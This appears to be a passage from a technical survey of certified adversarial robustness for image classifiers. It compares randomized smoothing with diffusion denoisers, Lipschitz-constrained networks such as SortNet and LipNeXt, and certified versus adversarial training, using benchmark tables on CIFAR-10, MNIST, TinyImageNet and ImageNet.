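$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. To denoise a copy with noise level σ, the defence finds the step at which σ² = (1−a_t)/a_t, multiplies the noisy image by √a_t, and runs the model once at that step. For σ = 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, a_t is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.89. The output goes to an ordinary pretrained classifier.

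A single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step uses all the information in the noisy image. Later steps add fresh noise and fill in details, so the denoiser partly determines the classifier's decision.

Without any training, the combination certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet images at radius 0.5, against 57% for the best earlier defence. It did worse than earlier defences at large radii, certifying 13.1% at radius 3 against a previous best of 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5%, with 91.2% clean accuracy.

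The CIFAR-10 result also gives a certificate for a small ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2.3/255, so this classifier's certified accuracy at 2/255 is at least 65.5%. The best certifiably trained network in the previous section reaches 65.08%, and certified training lowers its clean accuracy much more. The comparison is uneven because Carlini and colleagues' classifier was pretrained on a large collection of other photographs and its certificates are probabilistic. The advantage disappears at 8/255, which needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. A similar denoising classifier with σ = 1 certifies only 7.3% at radius 1.75, against about 35% for certified training.

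Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 pipeline processes 825 noisy copies a second on a data-centre graphics processor, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes two minutes. At that rate, the full test set takes two weeks on one processor.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoised image equals the clean image plus the error in the model's noise estimate, multiplied by a factor that grows with σ. At high noise levels the classifier therefore receives images unlike those it trained on. To address this, they adapt adversarial training. For each training image they draw random noise, change it by a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, denoise the result, and train the classifier on the output.

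The table compares certified accuracy at two ℓ2 radii, using the best σ for each.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% |

The 2025 figures come from 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The sampling error is about plus or minus four points on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet, so the three-point ImageNet gain at radius 0.5 could be due to chance. The gain at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, especially since Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues.

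### Choosing the noise for each image

The best σ differs between images. An image that stays recognisable under heavy noise could have a large radius with σ = 1, while one that does not may get no certificate unless σ is 0.25. But choosing σ based on the image breaks the proof, which compares votes at x and x + δ under the same σ. An attacker's perturbation could change the chosen σ, and the comparison would then no longer apply.

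*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant in a ball around the image, so σ can vary freely elsewhere. The proof uses another form of the theorem, which states that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the image moves by δ. Earlier proofs with input-dependent noise used the Neyman–Pearson argument, which allows σ to vary only a little.

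To certify that σ stays constant, Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as a classification problem with, for example, the classes 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and smooth that classifier too. The full procedure has two votes:

- A smoothed estimator picks σ for the image and certifies a radius within which this choice can't change.
- A smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to pick the label and certifies a radius for it.

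The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the label and for the choice of σ, so if these are 0.9 and 0.7, the certificate covers 0.7. The failure probabilities of the two votes add up, so each is allowed α/2 to keep the total at α. The estimator uses a fixed noise level at least as high as the largest available σ, because otherwise its own sampling limit would cap the final radius. With 10,000 noisy copies per vote, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

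Multiscale, the strongest earlier method with input-dependent noise, tries several noise levels in turn and keeps the largest that yields a certificate. Sun and colleagues compared both methods with fixed noise on ImageNet. The two rows for fixed noise use Carlini and colleagues' classifier without fine-tuning.

| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
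| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Two-vote method | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Two-vote method, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |

The fine-tuned two-vote method beats Multiscale at radii 0.5 to 1.5, but it doesn't beat fixed noise at σ = 0.5 until radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 can't certify anything. A perfect choice of σ would certify every image that either fixed level certifies, so it would match or beat the first two rows in every column. The method falls short of this because it sometimes chooses the wrong σ and because the estimator's own radius is sometimes the smaller one. Choosing σ per image gives one classifier that works over a wide range of radii, but a user who knows the relevant radius in advance still does better with a single well-chosen σ.

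Shpilevskiy and colleagues adapt to the image in a different way. Their diffusion model starts from pure noise and takes a noisy view of the image at many denoising steps. Each view reveals something about the image and uses up part of a budget fixed in advance. The sum of 1/σᵢ² over all views must not exceed 1/σ², so two views at σᵢ = 1.41 use as much of the budget as one view at σ = 1. A filter stops the views when the budget runs out, and the usual radius formula then holds for the whole process. On their 250 images at σ = 2, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0 from 26.8% to 32.0%, a gain of 13 images. At σ = 1 the simpler method was slightly better, with 62.0% against 60.4%.

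### A fast substitute that is not a certificate

Several groups have tried to avoid sampling because it is slow. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, needs only one pass through the network and some work on its last layer. It takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 9.8 seconds for sampling, and on a Raspberry Pi 4 it was up to 494 times as fast. Lin and colleagues' derivation and results don't support their claim that it preserves the formal guarantee of randomised smoothing.

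The method replaces the network up to its last layer with a linear approximation around the image, so noise in the input produces roughly normally distributed class scores. A second approximation converts these into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. The method then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the top class has the highest probability, computes a lower confidence bound on that frequency, and substitutes this bound for p in σΦ⁻¹(p).

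The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. The theorem needs a lower bound on how often the real network gives the top class to noisy images, and the method doesn't connect the confidence bound to that frequency. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the class scores vary little. But this result contains an unspecified constant, doesn't cover the error from treating the network as linear, and isn't used to compute the radius. A linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, but the noise at σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28 on CIFAR-10.

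Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports 75.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, at σ = 0.5. By the radius formula, the correct class must win at least 97.7% of the noisy votes on each image counted in that figure. But when the noise was actually sampled, as noted earlier, the correct class won more than half the votes on only 8.4% of images. If both figures describe the same network, as the set-up implies, the claimed vote share is wrong for at least two-thirds of the test set. The method may still be a useful quick estimate of how far an image lies from the decision boundary, but its radii are not certificates for the smoothed classifier.

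### Edits to text

Gaussian noise can't sensibly be added to words, but smoothing also works with other random changes. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the method to any random change to the input, provided one can bound how much an attacker's edit shifts the distribution of the changed inputs. For a text classifier, the random change can be to hide most of the words. Suppose a text has 100 words, each vote uses 10 of them chosen at random, and an attacker replaces three. A vote misses all three replaced words with probability (90·89·88)/(100·99·98), or about 73%, and in those cases the classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack. The edit can therefore move any class's vote share by at most about 27 percentage points, so a class with 80% of the votes keeps its majority. This certificate covers replaced words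 but not inserted ones, and it protects a label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", rather than the free text that a language model writes. Smoothing a system built on a language model also doesn't necessarily protect it against edited text. For example, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to numerical measurements of network traffic, so its certificates cover only changes to those numbers.

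## Certificates from limiting how fast the network can change

Randomised smoothing needs thousands of passes through the network because its proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. If the network's class scores can change only slowly as the image changes, one pass is enough. The margin at the image then shows how far an attacker must move it before another class can score as high.

A function F is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

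$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The smallest L for which this holds is the function's Lipschitz constant, or its greatest steepness. The function 3x has constant 3 and ReLU has constant 1, while x² has none because it gets steeper without limit. A classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, so the limit applies to the scores that determine the label.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the scores are L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 and frog leads truck by m. A perturbation of length r moves the whole list of scores by a distance of at most L·r. The attacker gains most if all of that movement goes into lowering frog and raising truck by equal amounts. Each of the two scores then changes by L·r/√2, and the margin shrinks by √2·L·r. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

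$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The other classes score at least m below frog, so the same radius holds for them. With m = 0.8 and L = 1, the radius is 0.57, or 144/255. If the budget and L are both measured in ℓ∞, each score can change by the full L·r, so the radius is m/(2L).

An ordinary forward pass gives m. L depends only on the network, so the user computes it once for all images. The certificate then takes one division and no sampling. It depends only on the ratio of m to L, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it.

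L must not be too small. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that the power method, a common way of computing a layer's constant, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. They also report that researchers found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, a well-known method of this kind. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST digits at radius 1.58 for a network that attacks could still fool within that radius.

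### Why an ordinary network gets a useless bound

A linear layer's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. The product of the layers' norms is a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. If this overstates the stretch by a factor of two per layer, the bound for a 20-layer network is about a million times too large, and the certified radius is about a million times too small.

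A better estimate of L would not give an ordinary network a large certified radius, because its margin really does change quickly. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

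Both problems go away if every layer is 1-Lipschitz and preserves length. Orthogonal matrices do this because they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. The product of their norms is 1, which doesn't overestimate how much they can stretch a vector together, because each matrix scales all directions equally.

Trainers have several ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal. A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix is simple, but leaves W only nearly orthogonal. Most methods instead train a free matrix θ and compute W from it by a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, such as

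$$W = \exp(\theta-\theta^{\top})$$

For a 2 by 2 matrix, this is a rotation whose angle is the difference between θ's two off-diagonal entries. W stays a rotation however gradient descent changes θ. A third approach drops θ and takes each training step along the set of orthogonal matrices.

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, which make its certificates valid but too small to be useful. The training loss therefore also encourages larger margins. To certify a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), the correct class's score must exceed every other score by √2 · 0.141, or about 0.2. One common loss subtracts this amount from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy.

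### What the network can no longer represent

In principle, limiting the steepness of the score does not have to reduce accuracy. With two classes, the signed distance from an image to the decision boundary is a 1-Lipschitz function, so every classifier has a 1-Lipschitz score that reproduces its decisions and certifies its true radius at every image. The accuracy loss comes from the layers people use to build the score.

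Multiplying the layers' norms can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2, and adding the two outputs can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, although |x| has constant 1. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 leaves |x|/2, which halves any margin built on it. The bound is loose because the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which shortens the vector.

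An activation called MaxMin, the simplest case of GroupSort, sorts its inputs in pairs. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it puts the larger first, and a last layer that subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2 recovers |x|. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length. ReLU networks can also recover |x| if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that such networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Whether this holds for several outputs, which classifiers need, is still unknown.

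ℓ∞ budgets are harder. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that linear layers followed by any activation applied to one neuron at a time lose expressive power in ℓ∞. In this norm, a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to at most 1. Suppose an image has d values, each 0 or 1, and the label is "on" if any of them is 1. The all-zero image is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from every "on" image, so an ideal classifier could certify a radius of ½. But a neuron that must react to any of d inputs has a total weight of 1 to share among them, about 1/d each. Switching on one input moves the neuron by only 1/d, and later layers can't amplify the change. The certified radius is then at most 1/(2d). With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.04/255.

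### SortNet

Taking a maximum avoids this limit. The largest of d inputs jumps from 0 to 1 when any one of them switches on, and the maximum is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. Zhang and colleagues built SortNet on this idea. Each neuron adds its own set of offsets b to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and computes

$$y=\sum_i (1-\rho)\,\rho^{\,i-1}\,|x+b|_{(i)}$$

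where |x+b| with subscript (i) is the i-th largest result and ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.5 and the results are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the neuron outputs 0.5·0.9 + 0.25·0.5 + 0.125·0.2 = 0.6. The weights add up to at most 1, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz. With ρ = 0, only the maximum counts, and SortNet becomes an earlier design called the ℓ∞-distance net.

Sorting thousands of inputs for every neuron would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues instead drop each input at random with probability ρ and take the largest survivor. In the example, with ρ = 0.5, the largest survivor is 0.9 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 0.2 an eighth of the time, so the average is again 0.6. Training on CIFAR-10 took 14 seconds per epoch on one graphics card, and certifying all 10,000 test images took 8 seconds. Verifying COLT's networks took roughly 100,000 seconds.

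Melis and colleagues compare SortNet with AD-CERT, their own training method for ReLU networks. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, using the best SortNet variant for each column.

| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

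SortNet's certified accuracy is 4.55 points higher than the ReLU network's at 8/255 but much lower at the two smaller budgets. It probably falls behind there because of what it learns, since its certificates are tight. At 2/255, it classifies 57.83% of the test images correctly under a PGD attack, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.9 points to its certified accuracy. SortNet has only fully connected layers, so it has to learn from scratch that neighbouring pixels are related. At 8/255, the ReLU network learned too little. It classifies only 36.69% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, fewer than SortNet certifies.

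### More data

Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant tend to underfit hard datasets, but the larger ones still overfit CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues added up to ten million images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch used 70% generated and 30% real images. SortNet's best certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 40.39% to 41.78%. LOT, a convolutional network with orthogonal layers, reached 69.05% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 3.95 percentage points above the best earlier result.

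The improvement came mostly from less overfitting. SortNet's random dropping of inputs also reduces overfitting, and without generated images, ρ = 0.85 beat ρ = 0 by 39.72% to 37.44%. With them, ρ = 0 was slightly better. Longer training helped most, and going beyond a million generated images hardly helped at any model size. Brau and colleagues cite a different result by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. The point at which more images stop helping may therefore depend on the model and the training recipe. Extra images don't help every certified method, and in a first trial by Altstidl and colleagues, they made a ReLU method from De Palma and colleagues much worse.

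### Larger models

Orthogonal convolutions are slow to compute, which for years kept most of these networks below about 100 million parameters. Transformers were not an alternative, because standard attention multiplies the input by itself and so, like x², has no Lipschitz constant. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed the convolutions. Their network moves some channels (the separate numbers stored for each position) one position up, down, left or right, so that neighbouring positions mix. A shift that wraps around at the edges only rearranges numbers, so it preserves lengths exactly. Hu and colleagues prove that such shifts, with or without a sign flip, are the only convolutions applied to one channel at a time that preserve lengths. Orthogonal matrices then mix the channels. The training steps follow the set of orthogonal matrices, using a fast approximation that is corrected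 once per epoch.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, 2022 | 18 million | no | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
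| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated data adds 6 to 12 points of certified accuracy, with the biggest gain at the largest radius. Doubling LipNeXt's size adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at the two larger radii. All three radii are small. A certificate at 36/255 in ℓ2 guarantees safety only from ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.65/255.

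Network size matters more on ImageNet, where these networks underfit. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The best earlier network, BRONet, reached 37.6% certified accuracy, or 40.7% when trained with generated data, which LipNeXt did not use. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which reached 22.4% certified accuracy, against 14.2% for an earlier network. On a subset of 400 classes, each fourfold increase in parameters, from 64 million to one billion, added 3 to 4 points of certified accuracy at this radius, with no sign of levelling off.

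Smoothing still does much better at that radius, where Carlini and colleagues' pretrained denoising classifier reaches 54.3%. LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its constant is valid then depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

### Combining the limit with randomness

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyCAS, which puts randomness inside a network with a limited Lipschitz constant. HyCAS replaces each convolution with three parallel branches whose filters have norm at most 1, and it draws new random filters and masks on every pass. It computes one radius by ordinary smoothing and another as a quarter of the margin, on the basis that the whole network is 2-Lipschitz, and returns the larger. Its certificates rely on 100,000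 random samples per image, so they are probabilistic and lose the advantage of needing only one pass.

HyCAS was tested on every fifth image in the CIFAR-10 test set and certified 56.7% of them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 36.8% at 1.0, using the better noise level for each radius. On 500 ImageNet images, it certified 55.6% and 41.1% at the same radii. These figures beat every baseline that Dhar and colleagues tested, but they did not include Carlini and colleagues' classifier, which did better on ImageNet at both radii.

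The guarantee also has weak points. Dhar and colleagues state that a stack of 2-Lipschitz blocks is 2-Lipschitz, but the constants multiply, so ten such blocks can have a constant as high as 1,024. Their algorithm corrects for this by shrinking the last layer, which shrinks the margins by the same factor. This matters because the 36.5% that HyCAS reports at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25 must come from the margin, since the sampling limit keeps smoothed radii below 1.0 at that noise level. The two radii also belong to different classifiers. If these disagree about the label, a small perturbation can change which radius is larger and therefore which label HyCAS returns.

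## Certified and adversarial training compared on accuracy and worst-case error

Certified training produces networks that a verifier can analyse, but for years papers on it rarely compared those networks with adversarially trained ones. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. They trained networks both ways on three image datasets, then compared their accuracy on clean images and under an extended version of AutoAttack. The comparison leaves out the certificates and shows how much accuracy a user gives up to get them.

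All methods used the same architecture on each dataset, except for normalisation layers added for one method. The architecture was a small convolutional network for MNIST, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 and a wider residual network for TinyImageNet. Three of the four certified methods are based on IBP: IBP itself, CROWN-IBP, and FAST-IBP, which has a better initialisation and a shorter schedule. The fourth, COAP, trains on the DeepZ relaxation, which is the tightest relaxation used by the four methods. The table gives accuracy under attack for adversarial training and for a leading certified method at each budget.

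| Data and budget | Adversarial training | Certified training | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 97.9% | 98.3% (FAST-IBP) | +0.4 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 90.5% | 94.2% (FAST-IBP) | +3.7 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.4 | 67.9% | 89.6% (FAST-IBP) | +21.7 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 0.75 | 96.5% | 90.0% (COAP) | −6.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% (COAP) | −4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.5% (FAST-IBP) | +2.3 |
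| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% (COAP) | −14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% (COAP) | −24.4 |

Adversarial training had higher clean accuracy than certified training in every row. At the budgets De Bartolomeis and colleagues chose for their main comparison, the gaps between the two methods reached 25 points in clean accuracy and 15 points under attack on CIFAR-10, and 35 and 20 points on TinyImageNet.

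On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget, certified training gave higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training, and the gap grew with the budget. This is probably because most MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1), so a network that effectively rounds each pixel at 0.5 erases any change of 0.3. A neuron that does this rounding stays on one side of its switching point for nearly all permitted changes, so even IBP can bound its output tightly. Rounding fails under an ℓ2 budget of 1 or more, because the attacker can turn a black pixel fully white.

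ℓ2 budgets are also awkward for IBP because it encloses every set in a box. In 100 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball of radius 1 lie at distance 10 from the centre, so the box contains many points that no permitted change can produce. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP kept 32.0% accuracy under attack and FAST-IBP only 15.1%, against COAP's 55.3%. The paradox that the loosest bound trains best therefore does not hold for ℓ2 budgets. It also failed at ℓ∞ 2/255, where COAP came first among the certified methods, which fits the later finding that tight bounds help at small radii.

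### What widens the gap

De Bartolomeis and colleagues looked for causes of the gap between certified and adversarial training, using images and an artificial dataset. The artificial data points lie on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, one for each class, so the researchers could set the margin between the classes exactly, as the difference between the radii. They compared adversarial training with COAP and found three factors associated with a wider gap.

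One factor is the shape of the permitted set, particularly whether it contains changes that point straight at the decision boundary. A test of this let the attacker move an input by at most ε, and only along k random perpendicular directions. With ε fixed, a larger k makes it more likely that one of the directions points roughly towards the boundary. At the largest k, COAP trailed adversarial training by up to 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 points in accuracy under attack on the spheres, and by up to 15 and 5 points on CIFAR-10.

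COAP's deficit under attack also varies with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, it grew from 1.6 points at an ℓ2 budget of 9/255 to 7.0 at 18/255, 14.9 at 36/255 and 24.4 at 72/255. The pattern is less regular for ℓ∞ budgets, where the deficit was 4.9 points at 2/255, 10.3 at 4/255 and 7.7 at 8/255.

The last factor is the margin between classes. As the spheres moved closer together, the gap grew to about 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 under attack. Researchers can't vary the margin in CIFAR-10, so this result comes only from the artificial data.

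De Bartolomeis and colleagues trace all three factors to unstable neurons, which can switch state within the permitted set. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces, and the bends between them occur where neurons switch. A boundary that has to pass through a narrow gap between two spheres, or keep a large distance from both, needs many bends, so many training points end up near a bend. The neurons that produce those bends are unstable for those points, which makes the relaxation loose. The enlarged set may then cross the boundary even when the true set doesn't, and the loss penalises the network for errors that no attacker could cause.

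Their counts fit this account. The number of unstable neurons, summed over all training epochs, rose with each of the three factors. But they could not change that number while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence is correlational.

Mao and colleagues later found that, in their CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255, about 0.97% of neurons were unstable after IBP training and 1.53% after MTL-IBP training, yet the MTL-IBP network had 11 points more clean accuracy. This suggests that unstable neurons do not in themselves make a network less accurate, but do so when the training loss penalizes them heavily, as the pure IBP loss does. MTL-IBP gives that loss a weight of about 1%, and a verifier handles the extra unstable neurons after training. IBP alone certifies 54.22% of the test images for the IBP-trained network but only 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network. The complete verifier MN-BaB raises these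 figures to 55.99% and 64.41%.

Mao and colleagues also measured how strongly each method constrains the weights, using propagation tightness. This is the ratio of the true width of the output range to the width that IBP computes, after replacing the network with a linear one that matches it near the image. Suppose two hidden neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output is their difference, which equals 2x₂. If each input can move by ε either way, the output moves by at most 2ε. IBP gives each neuron a half-width of 2ε and the output a half-width of 4ε, so the tightness is 0.5. A tightness of 1 requires that contributions from different paths never cancel, which greatly limits what the network can represent.

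At small budgets, the networks with the lowest tightness always had the highest certified accuracy. At large budgets this pattern no longer held, and all the networks had much higher tightness. This fits the stall in certified accuracy at 8/255, where a strong verifier does little to make up for weaker constraints.

Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues tested six certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found 2,350 test images on which none of the six could be certified. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would be 35. At 8/255 the count was 5,206, so even picking the best of the six networks for each image would certify less than half the test set.

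### One architecture, trained both ways

The methods that De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested all predate SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues included these three in *CTBENCH* and tuned every method, certified or adversarial, on the same network, CNN7. The adversarial methods were PGD training and EDAC, a variant with an extra gradient step that helps robustness carry over to new images. The table shows both, along with a leading certified method for each budget.

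| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈0% |
| | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | ≈0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈0% |
| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | ≈0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | ≈0% |
| | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | ≈0% |
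| | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | ≈0% |
| | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | ≈0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Adversarial training at the small budgets lowers this by one to three points, and certified training lowers it by about twelve points on both datasets.

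As before, "≈0" means that the verifier timed out on each of the first ten test images. These timeouts leave the network's robustness unproved, but they are not evidence that the network is weak.

Ten images are also a small sample. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) ran a verifier on 500 test images for each of several adversarially trained CNN7 networks, with up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of the images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. At 17.4% certified accuracy, a random sample of ten images would contain no certified images about one time in seven. The CIFAR-10 entries are therefore about right, but the TinyImageNet entries may be well below what a longer run would find.

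At 2/255, MTL-IBP is the better choice for anyone who needs a guaranteed limit on worst-case error. Its worst-case error on the test set is provably at most 35.59%, while the only proved limit for the PGD network is close to 100%. If strong attacks are accepted as a fair test, the PGD network is better, with almost ten points more clean accuracy and nearly five points more accuracy under attack. The trade-off is larger at 8/255, where the certified model has more than 24 points less clean accuracy and is provably robust on only about a third of the images.

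The two rows where certified training appears to beat PGD training under attack depend on weak adversarial training baselines. On MNIST, EDAC, another adversarial training method, beats TAPS by 0.36 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD network was trained for 240 epochs. Melis and colleagues found that a 30-epoch schedule with a different optimiser raises its accuracy under attack from 35.93% to 42.55%, while clean accuracy falls from 78.71% to 76.14%. The long schedule probably overfitted to attacks on the training images. MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack is 6.5 points lower than that of PGD training with the shorter schedule.

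The same suspicion applies to the 8/255 row in De Bartolomeis and colleagues' results, where the adversarially trained network kept only 30.2% accuracy under attack. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes a similar 2018 result, where IBP beat adversarial training under attack on MNIST at 0.3 and 0.4 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but with fairly shallow networks and long training schedules. MNIST at 0.4 is the most convincing exception, because IBP leads there by more than 20 points.

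Certified networks could also do somewhat better under attack than the table suggests, because Mao and colleagues tuned them for certified accuracy. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports that networks trained with certified-training losses resist attacks better when tuned for that instead.

### The gap between teacher and student

The newest measure of the gap between certified and adversarial training comes from AD-CERT, a method in which a certifiably trained student learns from an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture. Melis and colleagues compare each student with its own teacher, evaluating both with AutoAttack.

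| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Clean: teacher | Clean: student | Under attack: teacher | Under attack: student | Certified: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
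| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST, certification barely reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student is almost 20 points less accurate than its teacher on clean inputs and 5.3 points less accurate under attack. The 30-epoch PGD network is better than that teacher on both measures, and the student trails the PGD network by 22 points in clean accuracy and 6 under attack.

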